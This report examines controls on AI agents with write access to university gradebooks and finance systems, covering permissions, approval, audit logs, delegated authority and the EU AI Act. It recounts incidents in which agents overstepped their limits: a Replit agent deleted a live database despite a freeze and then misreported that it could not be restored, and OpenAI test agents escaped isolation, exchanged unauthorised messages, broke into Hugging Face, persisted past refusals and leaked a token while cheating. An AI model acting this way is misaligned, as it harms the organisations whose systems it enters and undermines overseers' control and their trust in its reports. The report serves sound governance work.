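# Permissions, change control and audit logs for AI agents that handle grades or money in universities

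## How grades and payments are recorded, and where AI agents come in

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it act in other systems as well as produce text. In a university, those systems may include the gradebook and the purchasing system, where an error changes a student's record or spends money. Most of the controls on these agents existed before the agents did. Registrars and finance offices have long decided who may change a grade or approve an order, and have kept records of who did, but they designed these controls for people and for programs that follow fixed rules. An agent interprets its instructions and can misread them, and it can act on hundreds of records before anyone checks.

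An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other systems such as "fetch the essays for this course", "write this mark" or "place this order". Fetching the essays takes only read access, which lets the agent retrieve records without changing them. Writing a mark or placing an order takes write access, which lets it create, change or delete records. Read access is also risky, because an agent that can see student records may send them to an outside company. But only write access lets an agent turn a wrong answer into a wrong record. The University of Kansas distinguishes agents from chatbots on this basis in *AI Agents*, an advisory that its AI Privacy & Risk Council last updated in June 2026. It gives changed grades as one example of a mistake that an agent can carry out, "often before you can intervene".

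An agent's write access is separate from its autonomy. *AI Agents in Higher Education* (Burley, 2025), a white paper from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, defines autonomy as a system's capacity to operate without moment-to-moment human intervention. By that definition, an agent with write access to every grade in a course has almost no autonomy if a teacher must confirm each tool call. An agent that runs unattended all night has considerable autonomy, even if it can only read grades.

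### From a mark to a transcript

A grade passes through two systems. The learning management system (LMS), such as Canvas or Moodle, holds a course's assignments and working gradebook. The registrar's student information system (SIS) holds official final grades and transcripts. The instructor of record, the teacher formally responsible for a course and its grades, is accountable for the grades transferred from the LMS to the SIS.

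Take a course in which an essay counts for 40% of the grade, a midterm test for 20% and a final exam for 40%. A student scores 78, 65 and 70. The LMS works out the total:

0.4 × 78 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.4 × 70 = 72.2

If a C starts at 73 in this course and a C minus at 70, the student has a C minus. Suppose an agent enters the essay marks and transposes two digits, writing 87 for 78. The total becomes 75.8 and the student has a C. Nothing in the gradebook looks wrong, because 87 is a valid mark and the arithmetic is correct.

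At this stage the mistake is easy to fix. Marks in the LMS are provisional and the instructor can overwrite them. Most platforms also let the instructor hide marks from students until they are ready to release.

At the end of term, the instructor turns the totals into final grades and sends them to the SIS. Depending on the university, the instructor types them into a class roster, uploads a file, or uses a function that copies them from the LMS. The instructor then submits the roster, and the registrar's office posts the grades to the students' academic records. In North America, a grade usually becomes official when it is posted, though some registrars treat the instructor's submission as final. In British universities, marks generally stay provisional until a board of examiners confirms them. In each case, a grade in the LMS gradebook becomes official only through the action of someone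 with formal authority.

To correct a grade after it is posted, the instructor files a grade change with a reason, and a department head, dean or registrar often has to approve it. By then the grade has gone into the student's average, onto any transcript the student has ordered, and perhaps into a decision about academic probation or financial aid. The registrar can correct the record and issue a new transcript, but cannot recall a copy that a graduate school has already read.

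It matters a great deal which of the two systems an agent can write to, though perhaps less than you would expect from an organisation chart. The copying function transfers incorrect grades along with correct ones, so an agent that can write only to the LMS can still determine an official grade if the instructor submits the roster without checking it.

### From a request to a payment

Purchases leave a longer trail of documents. Suppose that a teaching laboratory needs 20 boxes of gloves at $45 a box, $900 in all. The usual sequence runs as follows:

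1. The lab manager enters a purchase request in the finance system, with the supplier, the quantity, the price and the budget that will pay.
2. Whoever is responsible for that budget approves or rejects the request. This should be someone other than the lab manager; the rule that no one person or agent may both request and approve the same action is separation of duties.
3. The university sends the supplier a purchase order.
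4. The gloves arrive and the lab records the receipt.
5. The supplier sends an invoice. The accounts office compares it with the order and the receipt, a check that accountants call a three-way match.
6. If the three agree, the university pays.

Two of these steps are hard to reverse. The purchase order normally becomes a contract once the supplier accepts it, and after the university pays, it has to ask for the money back.

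An agent filling in the request might write 200 boxes when the manager wanted 20, which raises the bill to $9,000. If the approver misses the extra zero, the supplier ships 200 boxes, the lab records 200 and the invoice is for 200. The three-way match passes because all three records agree. It can catch a supplier who bills for more than it delivered, but not a wrong order that the supplier filled correctly. The approval at step 2 is therefore almost the only check on this kind of error.

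Many small purchases skip most of these steps because the buyer uses a purchasing card. Universities give these payment cards to employees for low-value purchases, usually with limits on each transaction and on each month's total. The cardholder pays at the checkout and keeps the receipt, and a supervisor reviews the statement afterwards, sometimes weeks later. If an agent uses the card's details to place orders on a shopping site, only the bank's checks on the card are certain to happen before the money leaves.

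### Which controls act before an action, and which after

Permissions set in advance what actions an agent may take, on which records, for what amounts and at what times, and the receiving system refuses any tool call outside them. Approval holds a particular action, such as the order for gloves, until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. Change control is the procedure by which people propose, test, approve, release and, if necessary, undo a change to an official record or a working system, including the agent itself. An audit log is a lasting record, protected against alteration, of who did what, when, under what authority and with what result.

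Permissions and approval apply before an action. Change control also applies mostly beforehand, but it includes a way to undo a change afterwards. Audit logs help only after something has happened.

The transposed essay mark shows why a university would want more than one of these controls. An agent with permission to enter any mark from 0 to 100 can enter the 87. An instructor who approves a column of totals without seeing the marked essays will probably miss the error too. If the student never complains, and a student who has gained a better grade may not, the error can remain permanently. With a log of both the mark the agent received and the mark it wrote, someone could at least find this error later, along with any others from the same batch.

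### Three routes into the gradebook and the finance system

Some agents come built into a platform that the university already licenses, as the IgniteAI Agent does in Canvas. The vendor builds the agent and decides which tool calls it can make, and the university may acquire it without having set out to buy an agent. Smith (2026), in *AI has moved into universities' engine room*, a *Times Higher Education* opinion piece about British universities, complains that vendors put "smart" functions into standard upgrades, which then escape existing oversight. He also argues that most universities have no reliable inventory of the AI they run, because IT manages some systems, the registry manages others, and procurement teams sign contracts for features that nobody has examined closely. Smith offers no count to support this, and many of his examples, such as timetabling and plagiarism detection,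 are not agents. But the mechanism he describes is plausible and would apply equally to an agent with write access.

Staff can also build their own agents. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, for example, a staff member describes what the agent should do and connects it to files and other systems. The University of Kansas recommends Copilot Studio for agentic work by people signed in with a university account. It wants custom agents for internal use, and any connections to third parties, to go through IT review before deployment. With these agents, someone at the university has at least chosen what the agent can reach, but the IT office relies on people following the review rule to find out about that choice.

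The third route is an agent in a web browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, which needs no connection to the gradebook or the finance system. It reads the screen, clicks buttons and fills in forms under the login of whoever is using the browser. Many browsers and extensions now include such functions, according to the advisory from Kansas. If an instructor can edit grades on a page, so can the agent. A university could therefore have agents with write access to grades even if it has never bought, built or approved one.

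It is much harder to establish how often agents write to grades or ledgers on campuses. In 2025 Burley saw no strong examples of truly autonomous systems in higher education, only prototypes and small-scale cases. He classed the AI that universities used in purchasing as non-autonomous background systems, which find patterns in data while people set the goals. That assessment is now old for this field, and an agent can write to a record without being "truly autonomous". By June 2026 Kansas was warning its units that automating grading, HR or finance with agents presents "significant institutional risk", and was telling them to seek a documented review first. The advisory is evidence that the university worries about such uses, but not that an agent there has ever changed a grade.

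### How far staff use AI, and whether they know the rules

There are better figures for AI in general. EDUCAUSE, the American association for university technology, published *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* in January 2026. The report describes a survey of 1,960 people working in higher education, conducted from 29 September to 13 October 2025. Of the respondents, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months. Only 54% knew of any policy or guideline on such use, and 56% had used tools for work that their institution did not provide.

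EDUCAUSE broke the answers down by job to test whether the gap between 94% and 54% came from staff being unaware of policies that existed. Among executive leaders, 38% knew of no policy, as did 43% of managers and directors, 35% of technology staff and 30% of cybersecurity and privacy staff. Because these are the people who would write the rules or have to enforce them, EDUCAUSE concludes that many institutions have none. That seems right, although the last figure is based on only about 40 respondents, as cybersecurity and privacy staff made up 2% of the sample. The lack of rules does not appear to stop people from using AI, since only 15 respondents gave uncertainty about policy as a reason for not using it.

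The survey provides little information about agents. Its questions covered "AI tools", which included products such as Canva and Acrobat. In the most relevant answers, 33% of respondents had used AI to automate repetitive tasks or workflows and 22% to manage multi-step processes, but neither figure shows whether the tools could write to any system. At least ten respondents did name Copilot Studio. Faculty made up only 12% of the sample, so it included few instructors of record, and about nine in ten respondents who gave a location worked in the United States. EDUCAUSE and three partner associations distributed the survey by email, which may have attracted people who were more interested in AI than their colleagues. These limits do little to weaken the finding that nearly half of staff know of no rules for AI tools in general, so a university can hardly assume that staff know which agents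 may access the gradebook.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act will soon impose its stricter duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the annex as amended in July 2026. Point 3(b) covers AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" in education at all levels.

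The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which is meant to help the student improve. They classify a system as high-risk if it sets final grades or intermediate grades that count towards them. This applies even when the system only proposes a grade and a teacher decides. A tutoring program that only gives feedback falls outside this category, unless the teacher uses its reports to set grades.

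A system can be exempt if, for instance, it performs a "narrow procedural task". The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, gives a simple weighted-average calculator as an example of such a task. A system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them, cannot be exempt. According to the draft guidelines, AI systems in education are likely to do this often.

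The test does not depend on write access. Under the draft guidelines, a program that suggests essay marks is high-risk if the essay counts, even if the program cannot change the gradebook. An agent with write access that copies marks a teacher has already decided into the LMS looks much more like the calculator. The Commission's examples do not include such an agent, so its status is open, but it may well be exempt, even though it could turn a 78 into an 87. The Act's category is about machine judgement of students, so a university that used it to decide which agents need tight permissions would miss some of the important ones.

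Annex III does not mention procurement or payments. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The closest entry is the scoring of creditworthiness, which applies to individual people, not suppliers. An agent that orders supplies is not on the list, however much it can spend, so its limits have to come from the university's own financial rules. By contrast, the Commission's examples treat an automated check on who qualifies for a scholarship as high-risk because it affects access to education.

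The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed and does not depend on technical standards being ready. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Some state universities may count as public authorities, probably depending on national law. It is also unclear whether a vendor that replaces the model inside a grading agent has significantly changed the agent's design.

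The guidance on what counts as high-risk is less settled than the dates. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. FE News' *The EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not govern British colleges that use AI solely within the UK, but it can apply where someone uses the system's output inside the EU. By the same reasoning, most grading in American universities would fall outside the Act, though programmes they teach in Europe are a likely exception.

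## Incidents that led to calls for tighter control

Software without AI has already left wrong grades in Canvas at several institutions. Two cases from 2024 and 2025 are relevant because the programs at fault put marks into the gradebook without a person looking at each one, as a grading agent would.

### A test copy with live access at Alberta

Some courses at the University of Alberta use STACK, a program that sets and marks mathematics homework and sends the scores to Canvas. In autumn 2025 the vendor that hosts STACK copied the server while preparing an upgrade. The copy held students' work as it stood on 20 September and kept the original's connection to the live Canvas gradebook, so it began sending old scores to Canvas, where they replaced newer ones. The copy changed a score only where the old and new versions differed, according to *RESOLVED*, a notice from the university's Canvas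 support team (Laurie, 2025).

If a student had 6 out of 10 on 20 September and raised it to 9 in October, the grade would have gone back to 6. Like the 87 in the essay example, the 6 would not have looked wrong in the gradebook.

The university reported the problem to the vendor at 5 p.m. on 29 October, and the vendor found the cause four hours later. The vendor corrected most of the scores by 3 November, but the university found some that were still wrong. A new search of the database found more altered grades and some false positives, so the vendor refined the search and tested again before finishing the corrections on 7 November. Laurie does not say how many students the error affected or when the first score changed. The error went unnoticed for at most 39 days, because the copy dated from 20 September.

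The repair caused another problem because Canvas could accept a corrected score only as a new attempt, which it marked as late. Instructors who had set Canvas to deduct marks for lateness automatically had to remove the penalties by hand. For example, if the homework was due on 30 September and the instructor deducted 2% of the available marks for each day, a correct 9 out of 10 restored on 7 November would count as 38 days late and lose 7.6 marks. The resulting score of 1.4 would be lower than the 6 it replaced.

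The copy did not need to write to the live gradebook. Under least privilege, the rule that a program or agent gets only the access its task needs, it would not have been able to. Change control also failed, since nobody checked the copy's connections before switching it on. A university that tests a grading agent on a copy of a course could make the same mistake, because copying the course may also copy its connections. The record of past attempts that Canvas keeps for each assignment did help at Alberta, because instructors could open it and see the order in which a student's scores had arrived.

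### Attendance grades that stopped updating

The second error lasted much longer. It affected Roll Call, an attendance tool in Canvas that lets instructors count attendance towards the final grade. Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, says that an automatic background job became stuck at some institutions. Attendance grades there stopped updating correctly on 1 May 2024, and Instructure did not fully resolve the issue until 17 July 2025.

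Instructure says most of the differences were small and did not affect final grades, though it wants each affected institution to check. A small difference can still change a letter grade near a cutoff. If attendance counts for 10% of a course, and a student's attendance score stays at 70 when it should have risen to 95, the total is 2.5 points too low. A student who should have 74 and a C gets 71.5 and a C minus.

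The period covers the whole 2024–25 academic year, so many of these courses would have ended, and registrars would have posted the grades, before the fix. Any wrong grade already posted needed a formal grade change instead of a quick edit in the LMS. Instructure says it waited to make a public statement until it had reviewed the grading rules and course settings involved, which is a fair reason for some delay. It does not say how it discovered the problem or how many institutions it contacted.

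This kind of error is hard to see because the program wrote nothing. An instructor at Alberta could at least notice that a score had changed, whereas Roll Call left an old grade in place when it should have been updated. According to Instructure, the attendance records themselves remained correct throughout, so a very simple program could have found the error by recalculating the attendance grade from those records each night, comparing it with the gradebook and reporting any difference. This is a deterministic check, in which ordinary code enforces a rule and gives the same answer every time. It would work just as well on an agent that stopped halfway through a class list and reported that it had finished.

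### A freeze that existed only in the instructions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. Lemkin had told the agent that a freeze was in effect, meaning nobody was allowed to change the working system. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

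Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent and published screenshots of the exchange on X. According to one of the agent's replies, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

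Much of the detail comes from one user's posts, but the failure is clear enough. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent had write access to the live database throughout. A grading agent told not to change marks after the release date could fail in the same way. If the LMS blocks all writes from the agent after that date, the agent can't change marks there even if it misreads the instruction.

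The false statement about recovery also matters, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. An agent's description of what it has done, or of what can be undone, comes from the same model that made the mistake, so it cannot replace a log kept by another system.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents that drew the most public attention came a year later and were much larger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents got out of the isolated environment, exchanged messages that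 OpenAI had not authorised, and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test questions.

Warnings had come weeks earlier:

- In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
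- On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It closed off some of the agents' access, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. The people leading the response did not know about the messages.
- From 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July one of OpenAI's own alerts led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the attack the next day.

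Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI made the connection about eight weeks after the earliest observation inside the company.

Both the isolation and the response to the alerts failed. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June and staff looked at its output, but OpenAI had no rule that decided the response in advance, such as stopping any test in which an agent reaches a system outside its environment. Universities could set a similar rule that suspends a grading agent after one attempt to write to a course outside its scope, until someone has investigated the attempt. This would also stop some harmless runs, but a delay usually matters little for a job like entering marks.

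Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also highlights the finding that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time to work on it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

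It would be a stretch to generalize from these agents to one that copies essay marks, because OpenAI was testing highly capable models on hacking, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Still, many office tasks cannot be completed as stated. If an instructor tells an agent to enter a mark for all 200 students and three essays are missing, the agent needs a permitted way to stop, such as leaving the three cells blank and reporting them. Otherwise, it might fill the cells anyway.

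On 4 August, state attorneys general told OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded an immediate response and asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant records.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the attack, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases in which its agents had exceeded their limits. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, and by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). OpenAI expects to notify more.

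TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not prove a break-in. The activity OpenAI has found ranges from bypassing access controls, or using login details left exposed, to posting unwanted messages on public pages. It has found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

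The agents used the websites of universities and other organisations. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes OpenAI's explanation that models doing research tasks "are often directed toward authoritative sources of public information". An agent looking for health statistics or a historical photograph will often end up on a university's site.

The review, which reconstructs agents' actions after the fact, uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, TechSpot reports. AI systems pick out possible cases and human investigators examine the evidence. OpenAI had kept the records but had not been searching them for this behaviour at the time. No university has anything like 50 petabytes of agent records, but an IT office that logs every tool call and never looks at the log would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

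Independent researchers found several of the cases before OpenAI disclosed them, by matching phrases and usernames in messages that agents had left on public wikis, text-sharing sites and other pages. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* describes six such sets of findings. The investigators' counts differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number of previously undisclosed sites above ten. Reuters judged that the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

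OpenAI had known about some of this activity but had not disclosed it. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting misbehaviour by models during training, testing and use. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, notes that some experts want regulation that would force companies to make such incidents public.

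### The Medicare portal and the delay in reporting it

One confirmed case involved an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on medicines and on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of its training when it met an access barrier. It tried other routes and got in. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that, according to the government, the agent reached both public and non-public files. Officials said that the portal holds no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised.

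OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The public learned of it on 23 September, and the government is now investigating. The harm seems to have been slight, but the agency could not have known that in advance. If the files had held personal data, the people affected would have gone three months without a warning.

In *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites* (The Indian Express), Chetan Arora, who teaches software engineering at Monash University, argues that most monitoring looks for large, obvious spikes in activity and misses the pattern that mattered here, which he calls "persistence past a refusal". Watching for this pattern in a gradebook would take little effort. Suppose the LMS refuses an agent's request to change a mark because the assignment has closed, and a minute later the agent tries to reopen the assignment.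 Each request might look routine on its own. To connect them, the university would need a log that includes refused requests as well as successful ones.

Detection can be much faster when a monitor is already set up to catch the behavior. In September another OpenAI agent, working in a restricted environment, contacted an outside chatbot. The Indian Express reports that a monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

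### A university's own agents and other people's

The reports about outside agents name three universities, none of which was running the agents. Sandle (2026), in *Rogue AI agents found using Canadian university web tools to communicate*, reports that OpenAI's agents used a University of Toronto web tool to exchange information. Nolan reports that agents requested a single Vanderbilt University campus news address tens of thousands of times and left traces, including one user's access key, in a public log.

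The University of New Mexico's digital library is a less certain case. Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found that agents tried seven times in late May to get around the library's security, apparently to obtain a photograph. It found no evidence that any attempt succeeded. Mint reports that Transluce saw similarities to a group of agents already linked to OpenAI in two of its cases, but the New Mexico attempts were not among them.

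A university can limit its own grading agent to one course, cap its purchasing agent's spending, and switch either of them off. It has no such control over an agent that OpenAI, or anyone else, sends to its website. The university does not know that agent's instructions, cannot change its permissions, and may not even learn that the visitor was an agent. It can still decide which pages are public, which actions need a login, and how many requests a server will accept from one source.

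A browser agent falls somewhere between these cases, since an outside company made it but it works under an instructor's login. The university can discipline an instructor who breaks its policy, but the policy places no technical limit on the agent.

Leaked login details can also remove the difference between a university's own agent and an outside one. TechSpot describes an OpenAI model that posted a researcher's access token, a digital key, in a public place while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. If a university's agent leaked its gradebook token this way, an outside agent that found it could enter marks with whatever permissions the university had granted its own agent. Narrower permissions would limit what the outside agent could do.

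### Has an agent changed a grade or misspent university money?

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of an AI agent altering an official university grade or misspending a university's money. The Alberta and Roll Call cases involved grades but no AI. The Replit agent worked for a private customer, and the reports about OpenAI's agents at universities concern websites and web tools, not student records or payments. On this evidence, the risk that AI agents pose to university grades and budgets is inferred from other organisations and other kinds of software.

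People, rather than AI agents, committed the known cases of deliberate harm on campuses. For example, students changed grades with stolen passwords, and a Yale employee carried out a large purchasing fraud. Even a dispute over a grade changed from an F to a D depended on who had the authority to change it.

The absence of a reported case is fairly weak evidence that agents are safe in these roles. Few universities may have given them write access yet, in which case there has been little opportunity for error. An instructor might also have fixed an error without reporting it. Grade records are private, and a university that found a wrong mark would normally tell the student and the registrar, not the press. Alberta's error is public only because its support team posted a notice for instructors. In many systems, a mark that an agent enters under an instructor's login looks the same as one the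 instructor typed, so a university might correct it without learning that an agent had entered it.

### What companies report in surveys

Surveys of other organisations suggest that unwanted actions by agents are common. The two main surveys come from Salt Security and Delinea, which have an interest in that finding because they sell products for controlling what agents and other software can reach.

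Salt surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and 49.8% said that in the past 12 months an AI agent had taken, or they suspected it had taken, an action that their organisation did not intend, expect or authorise. The headline of Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that half of companies confirmed such actions, but the figure also includes suspected cases. An unexpected action may also have done no harm.

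Among the respondents who reported such an action, 53.9% said it involved requests or transactions with outside systems, and 41.9% said an agent had modified or deleted data. The second group is about 21% of the whole sample. That figure is the most relevant to a registrar, because an unwanted grade change would count as modified data.

Only 12.5% of the respondents could consistently trace every agent's full sequence of actions, from instruction to outcome, and 15.7% could reconstruct an agent's previous day within minutes. While 17.5% could automatically stop an agent in the middle of an action, 56.1% relied on someone stepping in within minutes. An agent can enter marks for a whole lecture course in that time. Campus Technology's *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (2026) also reports that 86.4% of respondents had at least one agent in operation, so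 the sample leans towards organisations that already use them.

Delinea surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 879 whose organisations use AI in critical business applications, 84% had at least one AI-related incident in the past year, according to a separate Campus Technology article, also titled *Survey* (2026). Some described incorrect financial transactions or actions by AI that they could not trace or explain.

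The 84% must include incidents with AI other than agents, such as programs that only produce text or forecasts. Only 35% of the organisations surveyed, or 350 at most, had deployed agents that can act in business applications, while about 738 (84% of 879) reported an incident. Even if every organisation with such an agent had an incident, more than half of those reporting one had no such agent.

Delinea's respondents were also more confident in their controls than their own answers justified. Although 95% believed their access controls would withstand an outside audit, 26% reported audit findings about access that had recurred in consecutive years. Only 11% of the organisations using AI thought their governance and security controls were keeping pace with it.

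Campus Technology gives no separate figures for universities, and a company's finance department is an imperfect guide to a registrar's office. Some of Delinea's respondents had found agents still running after the employees who deployed them had left. That finding probably applies to universities too, because they have a high turnover of teaching assistants and temporary staff. An agent that one of them connected to a gradebook could keep entering marks long after that person left.

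## Agent identity and delegated authority

When a registrar finds a wrong mark, they first need to establish whether the instructor or an agent entered it and, if it was an agent, who allowed it to. How the university connected the agent determines whether the gradebook's history shows this.

An identity is the name or number a system uses to identify one person or program, such as a staff account name. Authentication proves that whoever is connecting holds that identity, for instance with a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation determines what that identity may do. An instructor who authenticates correctly may still not be authorised to change grades in a colleague's course.

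Delegation means that a person or office gives an agent part of its own authority, in a way others can verify. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want the receiving system to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. Under impersonation, the agent acts as the person, and the receiving system can't tell them apart. This can happen without bad intent, as when an agent logs in with a password that an instructor willingly gave it.

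### When the agent uses a person's login

The easiest arrangement is to give the agent an instructor's password, or to let a browser agent work in a window where the instructor has already logged in. Suppose an agent working for an instructor called Rivera enters the wrong essay mark from the earlier example, 87 instead of 78. The gradebook's history might then contain this line (all the sample lines in this section are illustrations, not copies of any product's format):

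```
12 Mar 02:13 | student 4417 | Essay 1 | mark 87 | by M. Rivera
```

An investigator can conclude that someone or something with access to Rivera's account entered 87. It could have been Rivera, her agent, or a thief with her password. Many instructors mark at night, so the hour, though suspicious, doesn't settle which.

A criminal case at the University of Iowa shows how such a line can mislead. Trevor Graves, a student, installed keyloggers, which record what people type, on university computers and collected professors' usernames and passwords. He used them to log in to the university's course platform and change grades for himself and five other students, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, in *Former Student Sentenced for Causing Damage to University of Iowa Computer Network* (2018). He pleaded guilty in April 2018. That August a judge sentenced him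 to four months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $67,900 in restitution, about what the university had spent on its investigation and better security.

iNFOnews' *Ex-Iowa college student charged in high-tech cheating scheme* reports the FBI's allegation that Graves changed his own grades more than 90 times over 21 months, but the prosecutors' announcements of the plea and the sentence give no count. The plea announcement, *Former University of Iowa Student Pleads Guilty to Computer Fraud Charge* (2018), dates the start of the scheme to 7 March 2015, while the sentencing announcement says May 2015. Both give 15 November 2016 as the end.

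A history that recorded only the account holder would have attributed all these changes to professors who had not made them. An instructor exposed the scheme in December 2016 when she reported that someone had changed several of Graves's grades without her authorisation. Investigators then had to look outside the gradebook. They used text messages on seized phones and the network addresses behind suspicious logins, Wilkins says in *Story of Iowa Student Who Allegedly Changed Grades*. In a similar case at Rhodes College, a professor noticed that a grade was lower in her offline gradebook than in the online record, and the college's servers showed that someone had accessed her account from a residential network address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

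In both cases, the network address helped distinguish the thief from the professor. Neither case involved AI, but an agent with an instructor's login would leave an even weaker audit trail. For example, a browser agent running on Rivera's own laptop has the same address as Rivera.

Students have already been able to buy an agent that worked through their own logins. The company Companion promised that its agent, Einstein, would watch lectures, join online discussions and submit assignments from students' Canvas accounts. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that Companion withdrew it on 26 February 2026, days after the launch, because the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name had sent a cease-and-desist demand over the trademark. University security therefore played no part in the withdrawal.

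It is unclear how well Einstein worked. In The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students*, Tulane computer scientist Nicholas Mattei wonders whether it was real. If it worked as described, it would have been hard to catch. RobbieGrant argued in Instructure's user forum that it imitated an ordinary browser session too closely for standard login monitoring to detect.

A university login usually gives access to much more than the course platform. Damien Williams, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina, told Times Higher Education that the same details work for students' email and financial aid portals. *Awareness of Agentic AI*, from the University of Iowa, where Graves stole passwords, now warns that giving login details to tools like Einstein violates the university's technology policy. It adds that an instructor who did so would expose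 student records protected by FERPA, the American student privacy law.

### When the agent holds a person's token

A token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. In Canvas, a user can generate a personal access token on a settings page and paste it into a script or an agent. Instructure's *OAuth2* describes these tokens as "password equivalent" and suggests them for testing. It also says that developers violate Canvas's policy if they ask other people to generate tokens and paste them into an application, so a vendor that sets up its grading agent this way is breaking the policy.

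At best, the agent's mark would leave a line like this:

```
12 Mar 02:13 | student 4417 | Essay 1 | mark 87 | by M. Rivera | token "marking help"
```

The investigator now knows that a program probably made the change, because people do not normally use tokens by hand. But anyone who has copied the token can use it from anywhere, so the line does not prove which program it was. The last field may also be missing. The University of Missouri System's *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens* reports that Canvas's logs do not reliably identify the service using a token, and that the service's activity is difficult to distinguish from the user's own.

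Missouri also objects that a personal token bypasses multi-factor authentication, the second check that many universities require at login. The token carries all the user's permissions and can't be restricted to reading or to one course. An instructor who wants help with one set of essays therefore has to give the agent access to every course she teaches.

Missouri's complaint that the tokens last too long is now partly out of date. In October 2025 Instructure limited new student tokens to 120 days and made every user state a purpose for a new token, according to *Strengthening Security in Canvas*, which AlexisNast wrote for the company. Instructure disclosed a security incident on 1 May 2026 and expired all existing personal tokens over the following months. New ones now last at most 90 days, according to Ohio State University's *CarmenCanvas* (2026). Ohio State let instructors, but not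 students, create tokens again from 13 August.

BYU-Idaho went further by removing all existing tokens on 31 July 2026 and requiring users to request new ones centrally, according to its *Canvas API Token Request Process*. Students receive read-only tokens, which cannot submit assignments or post grades. Shorter lifetimes and central requests reduce the damage a lost token can do, but an agent using an instructor's token still acts in the instructor's name.

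### How OAuth passes on part of a person's access

The alternative in Canvas uses OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. It starts with a developer key, an ID and a secret that an administrator issues to the application. For Rivera's agent, the process would run as follows:

1. A Canvas administrator creates a developer key for the agent and lists the functions it may call. Canvas calls each permitted function a scope.
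2. The agent's web page sends Rivera's browser to Canvas with the key's ID and the scopes it wants, all of which must be on the administrator's list.
3. Rivera logs in to Canvas as usual and accepts or refuses the request.
4. If she accepts, Canvas sends her browser back to the agent's page with a code that works only once.
5. The agent sends Canvas the code along with the key's ID and secret, and receives an access token and a refresh token.
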